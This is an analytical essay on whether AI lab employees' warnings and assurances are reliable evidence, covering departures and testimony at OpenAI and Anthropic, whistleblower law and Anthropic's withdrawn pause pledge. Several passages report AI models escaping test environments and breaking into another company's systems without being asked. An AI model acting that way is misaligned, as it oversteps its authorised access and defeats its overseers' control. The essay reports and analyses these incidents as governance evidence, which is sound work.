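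Several differences between the studies could explain the results. One is that retirement contributions may be a poor measure of what employees believe. *The Purchase of Company Stock in 401(k) Plans* (2003), a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that employees put less into company stock when their plan offers more alternatives. This pattern is consistent with people dividing their money equally among the options. Someone with five options would put a fifth into company stock and someone with ten would put in a tenth, even if they had the same opinion of their employers.

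Employees have to choose to join an employee share purchase plan, and those who do are unusual. *Money Left on the Table* (Babenko and Sen, 2014) found that the average employee could gain $3,079 a year by buying shares at the discount and reselling them immediately, yet only 30 per cent took part. Those who did were better educated, more familiar with shares and less likely to make mistakes in valuing them. They could also sell within months, so information about the company's next year was much more useful to them than it would be to someone saving for a retirement decades away.

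Benartzi also had far fewer observations, which makes a modest effect easier to miss. *Employees' Investment Decisions About Company Stock* (2004) used records of 94,191 plan members and confirmed the link between past returns and investment in company stock. But retirement savers' choices may still contain a little information that Benartzi's 136 companies were too few to reveal.

The two results are compatible if employees as a group know something about their company's prospects but use that knowledge in only some of their decisions. *Information Dispersion across Employees and Stock Returns* supports the idea that they know something. It used CVs to track rank-and-file staff joining and leaving public companies, and found that these movements predicted unusual share returns. It also found signs that the moves reflected information about future profits.

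This weakens the rule that employees understand their own part of a company but not the whole. Collectively, they seem to have had useful information that investors had missed, at least about commercial prospects. But a frontier lab's commercial prospects and its net impact could move in opposite directions. Staff who buy shares because they have seen a powerful new model may be right about the profits, even if the same model speeds up the race between labs. Benartzi's finding also suggests that people at a lab that has grown rapidly for years may assume its future decisions will turn out equally well.

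Employees' purchases predict returns when researchers add up thousands of people's decisions and compare hundreds of companies, but any single buyer may know nothing. *Learning from Coworkers*, a study of the same kind of plan, found that employees were more likely to take part when their colleagues did, even when it compared only people at the same company in the same enrolment period. Some of the apparent consensus among staff is therefore imitation.

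### What employees' reviews reveal about misconduct

In 2016 regulators caught the American bank Wells Fargo opening two million fake accounts. Campbell and Shang (2021), in *Tone at the Bottom*, asked whether outsiders could have seen signs of such misconduct in employees' reviews on Glassdoor, a website where staff rate their employers anonymously. According to the blog post *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*, the data covered more than 4,000 public companies between 2008 and 2016, and the researchers extracted a vocabulary of over 11,500 words. They used statistical methods to find which words tended to come before violations.

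The resulting measure separated companies at high risk of misconduct from those at low risk, and improved predictions for cases that Campbell and Shang had not used to build it. According to the blog post, it gave at least a year's warning and detected the misconduct at Wells Fargo between 2009 and 2013. Some of the telling words are unsurprising, such as "harass", "hostile" and "favoritism". Others, including "bureaucracy", "compliance" and "meritocracy", sound almost neutral, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Good Jobs First, whose database of violations the researchers used.

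The reviewers described what it was like to work at their company. Their descriptions were informative when researchers compared them with thousands of others, even if the reviewers did not know that the company was breaking the law. This is a good reason to collect ordinary, anonymous accounts of life at AI labs, not only endorsements or warnings. An employee who would never accuse the company of anything may still mention that managers punish people who bring them bad news.

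Still, there are far too few frontier labs to build a measure like this one from scratch. A measure built on other companies would track the kinds of violation that authorities already detect and punish. A lab can do something very dangerous without breaking any law or making its employees unhappy.

Employees' ability to notice misconduct also depends on their role and location. *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* found that employee ratings fell by 0.20 standard deviations during financial misconduct, a drop far too small to see in one person's review. The fall was concentrated among older employees, those in the same state as the headquarters and those more likely to be managers. The researchers infer that other staff may hear about the misconduct only when it becomes public. This fits the earlier worry that Anthropic's technical staff may know little about its policy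 work.

### Engineers and managers at NASA

All of these studies combine many people's judgements, but the most useful information may be how insiders disagree. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, records NASA staff's estimates of the chance that a flight would end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. The estimates ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher figures and management the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

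Hindsight may have made some of the engineers gloomier, since Feynman was writing after the accident. Later flights provide a fairer test. NASA flew 110 more shuttle missions and lost one, Columbia, in 2003. One loss is too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and NASA had redesigned parts of the shuttle after 1986, but the result is close to what the engineers' figure predicts. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing any of those 110 flights would have been only about 1 in 900.

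Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' confidence. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep its funding, which would be a reporting bias. Or they may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so poorly with their own engineers, which would be a knowledge bias. Either would have misled a politician who asked NASA's leaders how safe the shuttle was.

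Everyone Feynman describes was an insider. Averaging the two extreme estimates would give a risk of about 1 in 200 and hide that the people who worked on the hardware put the risk a thousand times higher than the people who spoke for the agency. If a lab's engineers and executives disagree this much about a technical danger, an outsider should want to know who said what, and should usually give more weight to the engineers. But this is a single case, chosen because it ended in disaster, and worried engineers must have been wrong in many other organisations.

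The NASA example also doesn't fully contradict the lesson from Google, where people close to a project tended to be more optimistic. Google's teams were predicting whether they would meet their own targets, while NASA's engineers were estimating how often a machine would fail and could draw on experience of earlier rocket failures. An engineer at an AI lab may have comparable experience of how often a safeguard breaks in testing, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes.

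## Have the warnings of people who left AI labs held up?

Later shuttle flights roughly tested what NASA's engineers and managers believed about the danger. Warnings about AI labs from people who have left them are harder to test, because most of these people make several kinds of claim, and events can confirm or refute only some of those claims.

Some claims by former employees concern conduct, such as whether a lab made departing staff sign a contract. Documents and other witnesses can confirm these claims, sometimes within days. Other claims are predictions, which can't be checked until the outcome is known. The rest are overall verdicts, for example that a lab is reckless or that the world would be better off without it. No verdict of this kind has been settled so far, because that would require weighing all of a lab's effects and comparing them with what would have happened without it,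 which nobody can observe.

When documents have become public, they have usually supported at least part of what former employees said about a lab's conduct. But this sample is skewed towards accusations that turned out to be true, because reporters and senators look for documents when they already suspect something, and people soon forget accusations that lead nowhere.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

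When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he had to choose between nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned and his freedom to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and that OpenAI backed down once the press covered the story.

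His claim was among the easiest of its kind to check because it concerned a written contract. He also acted against his financial interest, since he expected to lose the money by refusing to sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in May 2024 that the exit papers should never have let the company cancel equity and that he had not known they did. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI this power, though the signature doesn't prove that he had read them. OpenAI told current and former staff that it would not cancel vested equity whatever they had signed, and it maintains that it never has.

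That may well be true, but a threat can silence people even if nobody carries it out. Before May 2024, people who left OpenAI had a large financial reason to keep quiet, so the small number of public critics was less reassuring than it seemed. The episode therefore confirms one complaint and also weakens the favourable evidence from those years.

People who own shares in a private company can usually sell them only in sales that the company arranges. A group of senators asked OpenAI to give up any power to exclude outspoken former employees from these sales. OpenAI repeated that it had never cancelled vested equity, but did not say whether it would do what the senators asked. It would probably not risk the bad publicity of excluding a critic, but a former employee with most of their savings in its shares might still stay quiet to be safe.

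### The promised 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share.

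Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, so he soon had an interest in a competitor's reputation. But the dispute is mostly about what OpenAI had promised, and its announcement is public. Many people inside and outside the company thought the promised computing power was for Leike's team. OpenAI later told the senators that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company.

The original wording doesn't fully support either reading. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet", but also wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. However, it promised the resources for aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety. Testing next month's product for harmful answers would count towards the total under the later description, but probably not under the announcement.

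The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 a few years later, the promised 20 units would be only 2 per cent of the later total. And because the four years run until July 2027, the company could give its alignment researchers very little for most of that time without breaking the promise.

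Leike's complaint that his team struggled for resources is still a claim about conduct, and OpenAI could settle it by publishing what the team asked for and what it got. OpenAI has the records and a motive to clear its name, so its failure to publish them is some evidence for Leike's claim, although companies also have commercial reasons to hide how they divide their computing power.

### Was Sam Altman honest with his colleagues?

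OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It brought him back within a week, after much of the staff threatened to leave. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the removal for OpenAI found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, but that his conduct did not require his removal.

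Witnesses repeated the accusations under oath in the spring of 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who helped start the company and left its board in 2018, had sued it for abandoning its commitment to remain a non-profit. His lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said that Altman had misled or lied to others, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. When a lawyer asked Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, whether by the autumn of 2023 she had thought Altman was honest, she paused for a long time and answered "Not always." Sutskever said he had spent more than a year collecting examples of Altman's failings as a leader. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, also described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

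Altman won, but the verdict has no bearing on whether these witnesses were right. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit, and it did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Sharon Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

All the main witnesses had a stake. Musk owns a rival lab. Murati and Sutskever each founded an AI company after leaving OpenAI, and the former directors' reputations depend partly on whether they were right to dismiss Altman. In Altman's defense, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest, and Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said he felt Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings. Altman testified that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

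Achiam's testimony is compatible with Murati's. He spoke only about his own experience, and an executive can be honest with one colleague and mislead another. His testimony would be strong evidence against the claim that Altman lies to everybody, but Murati's claim of "not always" is much weaker.

The trial also produced a private memo that Murati sent to Altman in September 2022, more than a year before the board acted and long before she had her own company. The later quarrel can't have influenced it. In the passages Reuters quoted, Murati complained of constant panic, chaos and a habit of doing everything at once, but she did not accuse Altman of lying. The memo therefore confirms that she had serious doubts about his management before she had a motive to attack him, but the case against his honesty still depends mainly on what people remember.

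The witnesses were also not fully independent. Sutskever said in an earlier deposition that the screenshots in a memo he prepared for the board had come from Murati. Even so, several people who had worked closely with Altman, and who had different reasons to resent him, described similar behaviour under oath. This makes it more likely that he misled some colleagues on some occasions. The testimony doesn't establish how often he did so or how much it mattered. It also doesn't establish whether he was worse than the heads of other labs, because there have not been three weeks of testimony about their characters.

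### Two resignations from Anthropic

Before 2026, few departing Anthropic staff had publicly criticized the company in this way. In February of that year, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team there, left with plans to study poetry and published a letter announcing his departure. He warned that the world was "in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, and wrote about how hard it is to let values govern actions.

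Sharma was leaving a well-paid job and wasn't joining a competitor, so there is little reason to doubt that he meant what he wrote. But his letter is very weak evidence about Anthropic's net impact, because he named no decision, test or broken promise that Anthropic or an investigator could have used to refute or confirm it.

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 was more informative. Coxon had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. His statement, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), contains all three kinds of claim.

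Most of Coxon's claims about conduct concerned what his colleagues believed. He wrote that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that many at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. He judged that neither company was acting responsibly and that no private firm should be taking this gamble.

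Two people still working at Anthropic then publicly backed part of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct about what staff believe, and put the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, posted in a personal capacity that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems.

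Employees confirmed that the company had no plan for its central problem, though they had little to gain by saying so when it was about to sell shares. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reasonably gives this admission as much prominence as the resignation. Coxon might have been mistaken about alignment research, which was not his job, but Hubinger worked on it. Hubinger also thought the company was trying as hard as it could, according to Insider.gr's Greek report *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*.

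The confirmation was only partial, though. Coxon's claim concerned the end of the decade, while Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years, so someone could agree with Hubinger and still think a catastrophe by 2030 very unlikely. Hubinger and Marks did not endorse Coxon's conclusion that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and both stayed. They also confirmed only that people at the lab hold the belief, not that it is true. The belief isn't limited to insiders, either. Nolan points to a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

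Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he had come to think that no company could responsibly develop AI that exceeds human abilities without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. This makes his criticism harder for Anthropic to answer, because better intentions or a stronger safety team would not resolve it.

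Anthropic did not immediately comment on his departure. Nolan writes that executives at both companies generally reply that more powerful models also seem better at following users' intentions most of the time, although the consequences can be worse when they don't. She also reports that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August, weeks after its models had broken into another company's systems. That fits Coxon's description of a race, although both companies had paused some training while they investigated.

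In October Coxon told the New York City Council that the leading companies do not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing objectives their developers never gave them, according to Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). The summer's incidents, which outside investigators have since examined, support this claim. As Marks had said, models from several developers had hacked their way out of test environments although nobody asked them to. Coxon also told the council that it was "extremely reckless" to go on building such models. That judgment depends on what would have happened if these companies had stopped.

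### Do senior staff worry more?

Marks also said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If Marks is right, the people with the widest view of the labs are the most concerned. At NASA, by contrast, managers' estimates of the danger were as much as a thousand times lower than engineers' estimates.

Senior staff may be more concerned because they see more evidence, or because they were more worried to begin with. Most of Anthropic's staff are recent recruits, and many of those who joined earlier chose the company because they already feared what AI might do. These early employees are now senior, and they would be more concerned than recent recruits even if they had learned nothing on the job. Marks gave no figures, so the two explanations are hard to separate. A survey that recorded when people joined and what they believed at the time could distinguish them.

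Other employees have described their leaders differently. In the Axios report of November 2026, multiple workers at frontier labs feared that executives would put profit before safety and had become "out of touch" with how severe the risks were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. These workers and Marks could both be right. An executive may sincerely fear extinction within ten years and still give too little attention to a bad test result this month. The companies' replies did not address the charge directly. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

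Coxon also complained that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If so, their public statements understate their concern, whereas the marketing objection depends on their overstating it. The complaint can't be true of every leader. Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, a figure Wiblin cites, and it is hard to see how he could be hiding much more concern than that.

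### The letter that the companies endorsed

Two months before Coxon resigned, employees who had no intention of leaving made a milder version of his argument. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter.

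According to Insider.gr, the letter's argument is that industry, governments and society may need the option of gaining time to deal with new risks, develop safeguards and strengthen oversight, and that competition makes it hard for any company to do this alone. The letter called for the means to slow down, but not for their use yet. Coxon went further, writing that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

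The signatories risked almost nothing, because their employers agreed. Fear of dismissal therefore probably kept few people from signing, which makes the letter a better sign of what people think, though not of their courage. Some may have signed because their chief executive had. The 1,300 signatories are also a minority of the people who work at these labs, since Anthropic alone had about four times as many employees that autumn. Those who did not sign may have disagreed or been busy.

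The letter shows that public warnings don't come only from disgruntled employees who are leaving. It is much weaker evidence that any particular lab does harm. Its argument about competition is close to the one Anthropic uses to justify its existence, and someone could sign the letter while believing that their employer is the least bad of the labs.

### OpenAI's safety culture in October 2026

David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its policy for dealing with severe risks, and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he complained that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length in *The Safety Culture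 at the Labs is Broken*.

OpenAI could check this claim against its personnel records. If the company employed such specialists but the person in charge of its safety reports had never come across them, that would be nearly as worrying as having none. Robinson wants labs to build in redundancy, as airports and power stations do, so that one tired person pressing the wrong button can't cause a disaster.

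Achiam, who had testified to Altman's honesty five months earlier, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct". He thought practices that had worked a year before were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. He was willing to side with a critic in October, so it would have been wrong to class him as simply a loyal employee after the trial. That willingness is also a reason to give his testimony about Altman a little more weight.

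Achiam also pointed out that Robinson had not arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk, and Mowshowitz describes Robinson's worries as mundane. A witness who did not share the assumptions of the safety researchers who resigned before him would be useful, but it is easy to overstate how much Robinson differs from them. He told a radio interviewer that he worried most about loss of control, meaning a system with its own agenda that people might find difficult to shut down, according to WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). He thought that danger was still some way off.

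He also told the interviewer that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and learning from the results had worked well for chatbots. Miles Brundage, another former OpenAI employee, regretted having helped to spread the idea because he thought it had given companies licence to ship products with flaws they knew about. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the method had been a massive success, and that if AI had now become too dangerous to scale much further, the company would have learned this through that method. The three largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about how to judge them.

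In the same month, three safety researchers published their own warning after OpenAI fired them over suspected leaks. The company had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October, after its security staff asked them to unlock their phones and show their Signal chats. The inquiry began with a September press article about the design of the company's Astra model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three wrote that the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

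OpenAI replied that its investigation had uncovered a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the full statement, which does not describe the breach. Wiblin thought the reasons looked like a pretext because the company gave each researcher a different one in meetings held at the same hour. The different reasons and simultaneous meetings are suggestive, but three people under a single investigation might well have done different things and heard the result on the same day. OpenAI holds the evidence that would settle whether the reasons were a pretext.

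One of the researchers' demands was that OpenAI keep its promise to let outside safety assessors into the company. OpenAI answered that it was finalising the contracts, and it signed with four assessors in November. The researchers may have worried needlessly, or public attention may have hurried the company along. Kokotajlo's case is similar, since OpenAI dropped the contract terms soon after he exposed them. When a warning changes a lab's behaviour, the harm it described may never occur, and a simple tally of outcomes would then count the warning as a false alarm.

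### Predictions that are still open

| Speaker | When | Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI | September 2024 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive in as little as three years | Three years end in September 2027; OpenAI says it has already built it |
| Zoë Hitzig, formerly of OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising will give OpenAI strong incentives to override its own rules | No date set |
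| Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic | September 2026 | Things could already be out of control by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic | September 2026 | More than a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years | Not yet due |

Saunders, who had left OpenAI in February 2024, made his prediction in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. It looks more plausible now than it did then. According to Reporter.gr, OpenAI told reporters in early September 2026 that its latest model represented AGI. But the company has a commercial interest in the claim, and people disagree about what would count as AGI.

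Saunders also told the senators that nobody knew how to make such systems safe and controllable. Two years later Hubinger admitted much the same about superintelligence, so this claim has held up. Saunders's third claim was that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. No public document has confirmed this. The escapes of OpenAI's own models in 2026 show that its internal defences had gaps, but these were different from the ones Saunders described, and the escapes happened two years after his testimony.

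Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned the week it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for the New York Times, she wrote that she expected the first advertisements to follow the company's principles but feared that later ones would not, because people had confided in the chatbot and the revenue would tempt the company to exploit what they had shared. OpenAI said that advertisements would not influence answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers.

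Good behaviour in the first year therefore isn't evidence against her warning. OpenAI has since been preparing to sell shares to the public. This strengthens the incentive she described but doesn't show that the company has acted on it. A fair test would compare the advertising rules OpenAI published in January 2026 with each later version and with what the chatbot does.

The two predictions about catastrophe are much harder to score. Coxon said that things *could* be out of control by the end of 2027, so he won't have been strictly wrong if they aren't. Hubinger's figure implies a nine-in-ten chance that people will still be here in 2036, so humanity's survival would barely show whether he was about right or far too pessimistic. Listeners who want to test people like Coxon and Hubinger need smaller predictions with dates, such as how often the next generation of models will break out of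 test environments.

### Google, Meta and the warnings that failed

Most of the well-known cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Who works at the two companies and how closely reporters follow them may explain this as much as how the companies behave.

Public evidence already supported part of what Yann LeCun said about Meta after he left. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, left at the end of 2025 to start a company built on a different approach to AI. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that the test results for Llama 4, which Meta had released the previous April, had been "fudged a little bit". The operators of a popular leaderboard had found in 2025 that Meta had submitted a version of the model that differed from the one it released. Meta had denied a more serious charge, that it trained the model on the test questions. LeCun stood to gain if people thought less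 of Meta's methods, but the leaderboard's finding did not depend on him.

Geoffrey Hinton, known for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. When a newspaper article implied that he had left to criticise Google, he objected and wrote that the company had "acted very responsibly". So someone can leave a lab to warn about AI and still think well of the lab, as Neel Nanda's mostly favourable remarks about Anthropic also suggest. Hinton's verdict is no easier to test than Coxon's, and ten years at a company can make someone loyal as well as knowledgeable.

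Former insiders' warnings that have clearly failed are hard to find. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Google said its staff had reviewed his evidence and found that it did not support his claim, and it dismissed him that July. Nobody has a test for sentience that could refute him outright. But colleagues with access to LaMDA did not back him in public, whereas Hubinger and Marks confirmed much of what Coxon said within a day or so.

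Musk's warning came closer to being proved wrong. In an email in December 2018, ten months after leaving the board, he gave OpenAI a 0 per cent chance of being relevant beside Google unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. OpenAI became the leading company in the field. But Microsoft began investing in it in 2019, so its resources did change, and Musk can claim he was right about what OpenAI needed.

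Few warnings are known to have failed, probably because many are too vague or too long-term to be proven wrong, and few people keep records of the ones that come to nothing. Until someone compiles a full list of warnings, including the forgotten ones, nobody can give a meaningful percentage for how often departing employees are right.

### How contracts and the law affect who speaks

The public hears only from insiders who are free to talk or willing to accept the consequences. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, objecting to broad confidentiality agreements that kept them from speaking about the risks they saw. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the signatories because those laws protect people who report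 illegal activity, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

California tried to close this gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law forbids developers of frontier models to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or to use contracts to prevent such reports. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The largest developers must also let employees report such dangers anonymously within the company.

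Few of the people in this section would have gained much from SB 53's protection. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which probably excludes a pretraining researcher like Coxon. It also covers only reports to the authorities or to people in the company with the power to act, so it would not have protected his post on X. Hitzig's worry about advertising and Murati's doubts about Altman don't concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 may bring officials better information, but much of that information will never reach the public.

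A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. They would have six years to bring a claim but would get no financial reward, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September 2026, Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and it was still pending in early November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, it will have to be reintroduced.

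Other federal proposals could weaken or replace California's rules. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan developed, would require companies to report safety incidents and submit to outside review. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the Act would put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan was reportedly rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than its own. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Wiblin reads Anthropic's draft bill as abolishing most of the same state laws. It is unclear how either plan would affect SB 53's protections for employees.

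Even under a good statute, retaliation would be hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in such a position can prove retaliation, and that coworkers draw their own conclusions. OpenAI also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, but he says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

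A company may dismiss a critic for a legitimate reason, and some critics do break rules. But other employees can't easily tell whether a dismissal was justified, so their safest response is to say nothing. Those who do speak are therefore more likely to be people who can afford to lose their shares, can easily find other work, or feel so strongly that they no longer care about the consequences. Colleagues with milder doubts, whose views might be more representative, mostly stay anonymous or silent.

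## Have insiders' assurances about their labs held up?

Current employees who speak publicly about their lab often defend it. Most of what they say is too general to test, but for more than two years Anthropic's staff could point to the company's written promise to stop building more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026.

### The pledge to pause

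The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which voluntarily ties the safeguards the company requires to the capabilities of its models. The first version, which took effect on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American government's rules for handling dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as making biological weapons, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Higher levels required stronger security and stricter testing. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release whenever it could build a more capable model but could not yet meet that model's requirements.

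The company also planned how a pause would work. Staff would test for dangerous abilities every three months, and each time a model's effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to leave a sixfold margin in effective compute, so that staff could stop training before the model became dangerous. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

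The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, but Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental. It could imagine loosening the policy substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe. It also wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

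Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft the policy, defended the approach in an article that October. He argued that anyone calling for a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and that labs should write such conditions into policies like this one. He also argued that labs would accept these limits more readily than an immediate halt, because they would give up only possible future gains, and that governments could later turn the limits into law. When a critic complained elsewhere that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that he was disappointed by such "exceedingly lazy takes".

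Anthropic described the policy in much the same way in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government. It said it was adopting the RSP unilaterally and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

In private, employees apparently went further. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and often criticises Anthropic, wrote in a comment on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the RSP bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast. By his account, they contrasted it with vaguer promises the company might have made and told him to hold Anthropic to it. Some said the company would pause if it could not protect its models from hackers backed by a foreign state.

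This is one critic's memory of private conversations, but people at Anthropic have since confirmed much of it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, accepted that the RSP had been easy to see as binding and that Anthropic was responsible for this. In an exchange reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Drake Thomas, another employee, said that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be. He thought this showed poor judgement and included himself among those at fault.

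### Version 3.0

The new policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund describe the changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, though the opinions are their own. Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. But it turned some of the stronger safeguards planned for later models, including security against theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will adopt them only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

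Anthropic replaced the pause pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists safety goals, which the company says are not hard commitments. The reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company decided to continue. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), slightly revised in April, keeps both.

The unilateral pledge had begun to weaken earlier. Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. So an employee who said in 2025 that the company would pause whatever its rivals did went beyond the written policy. But that exception applied when another developer was already creating the danger, whereas Anthropic can now reach a threshold first and carry on.

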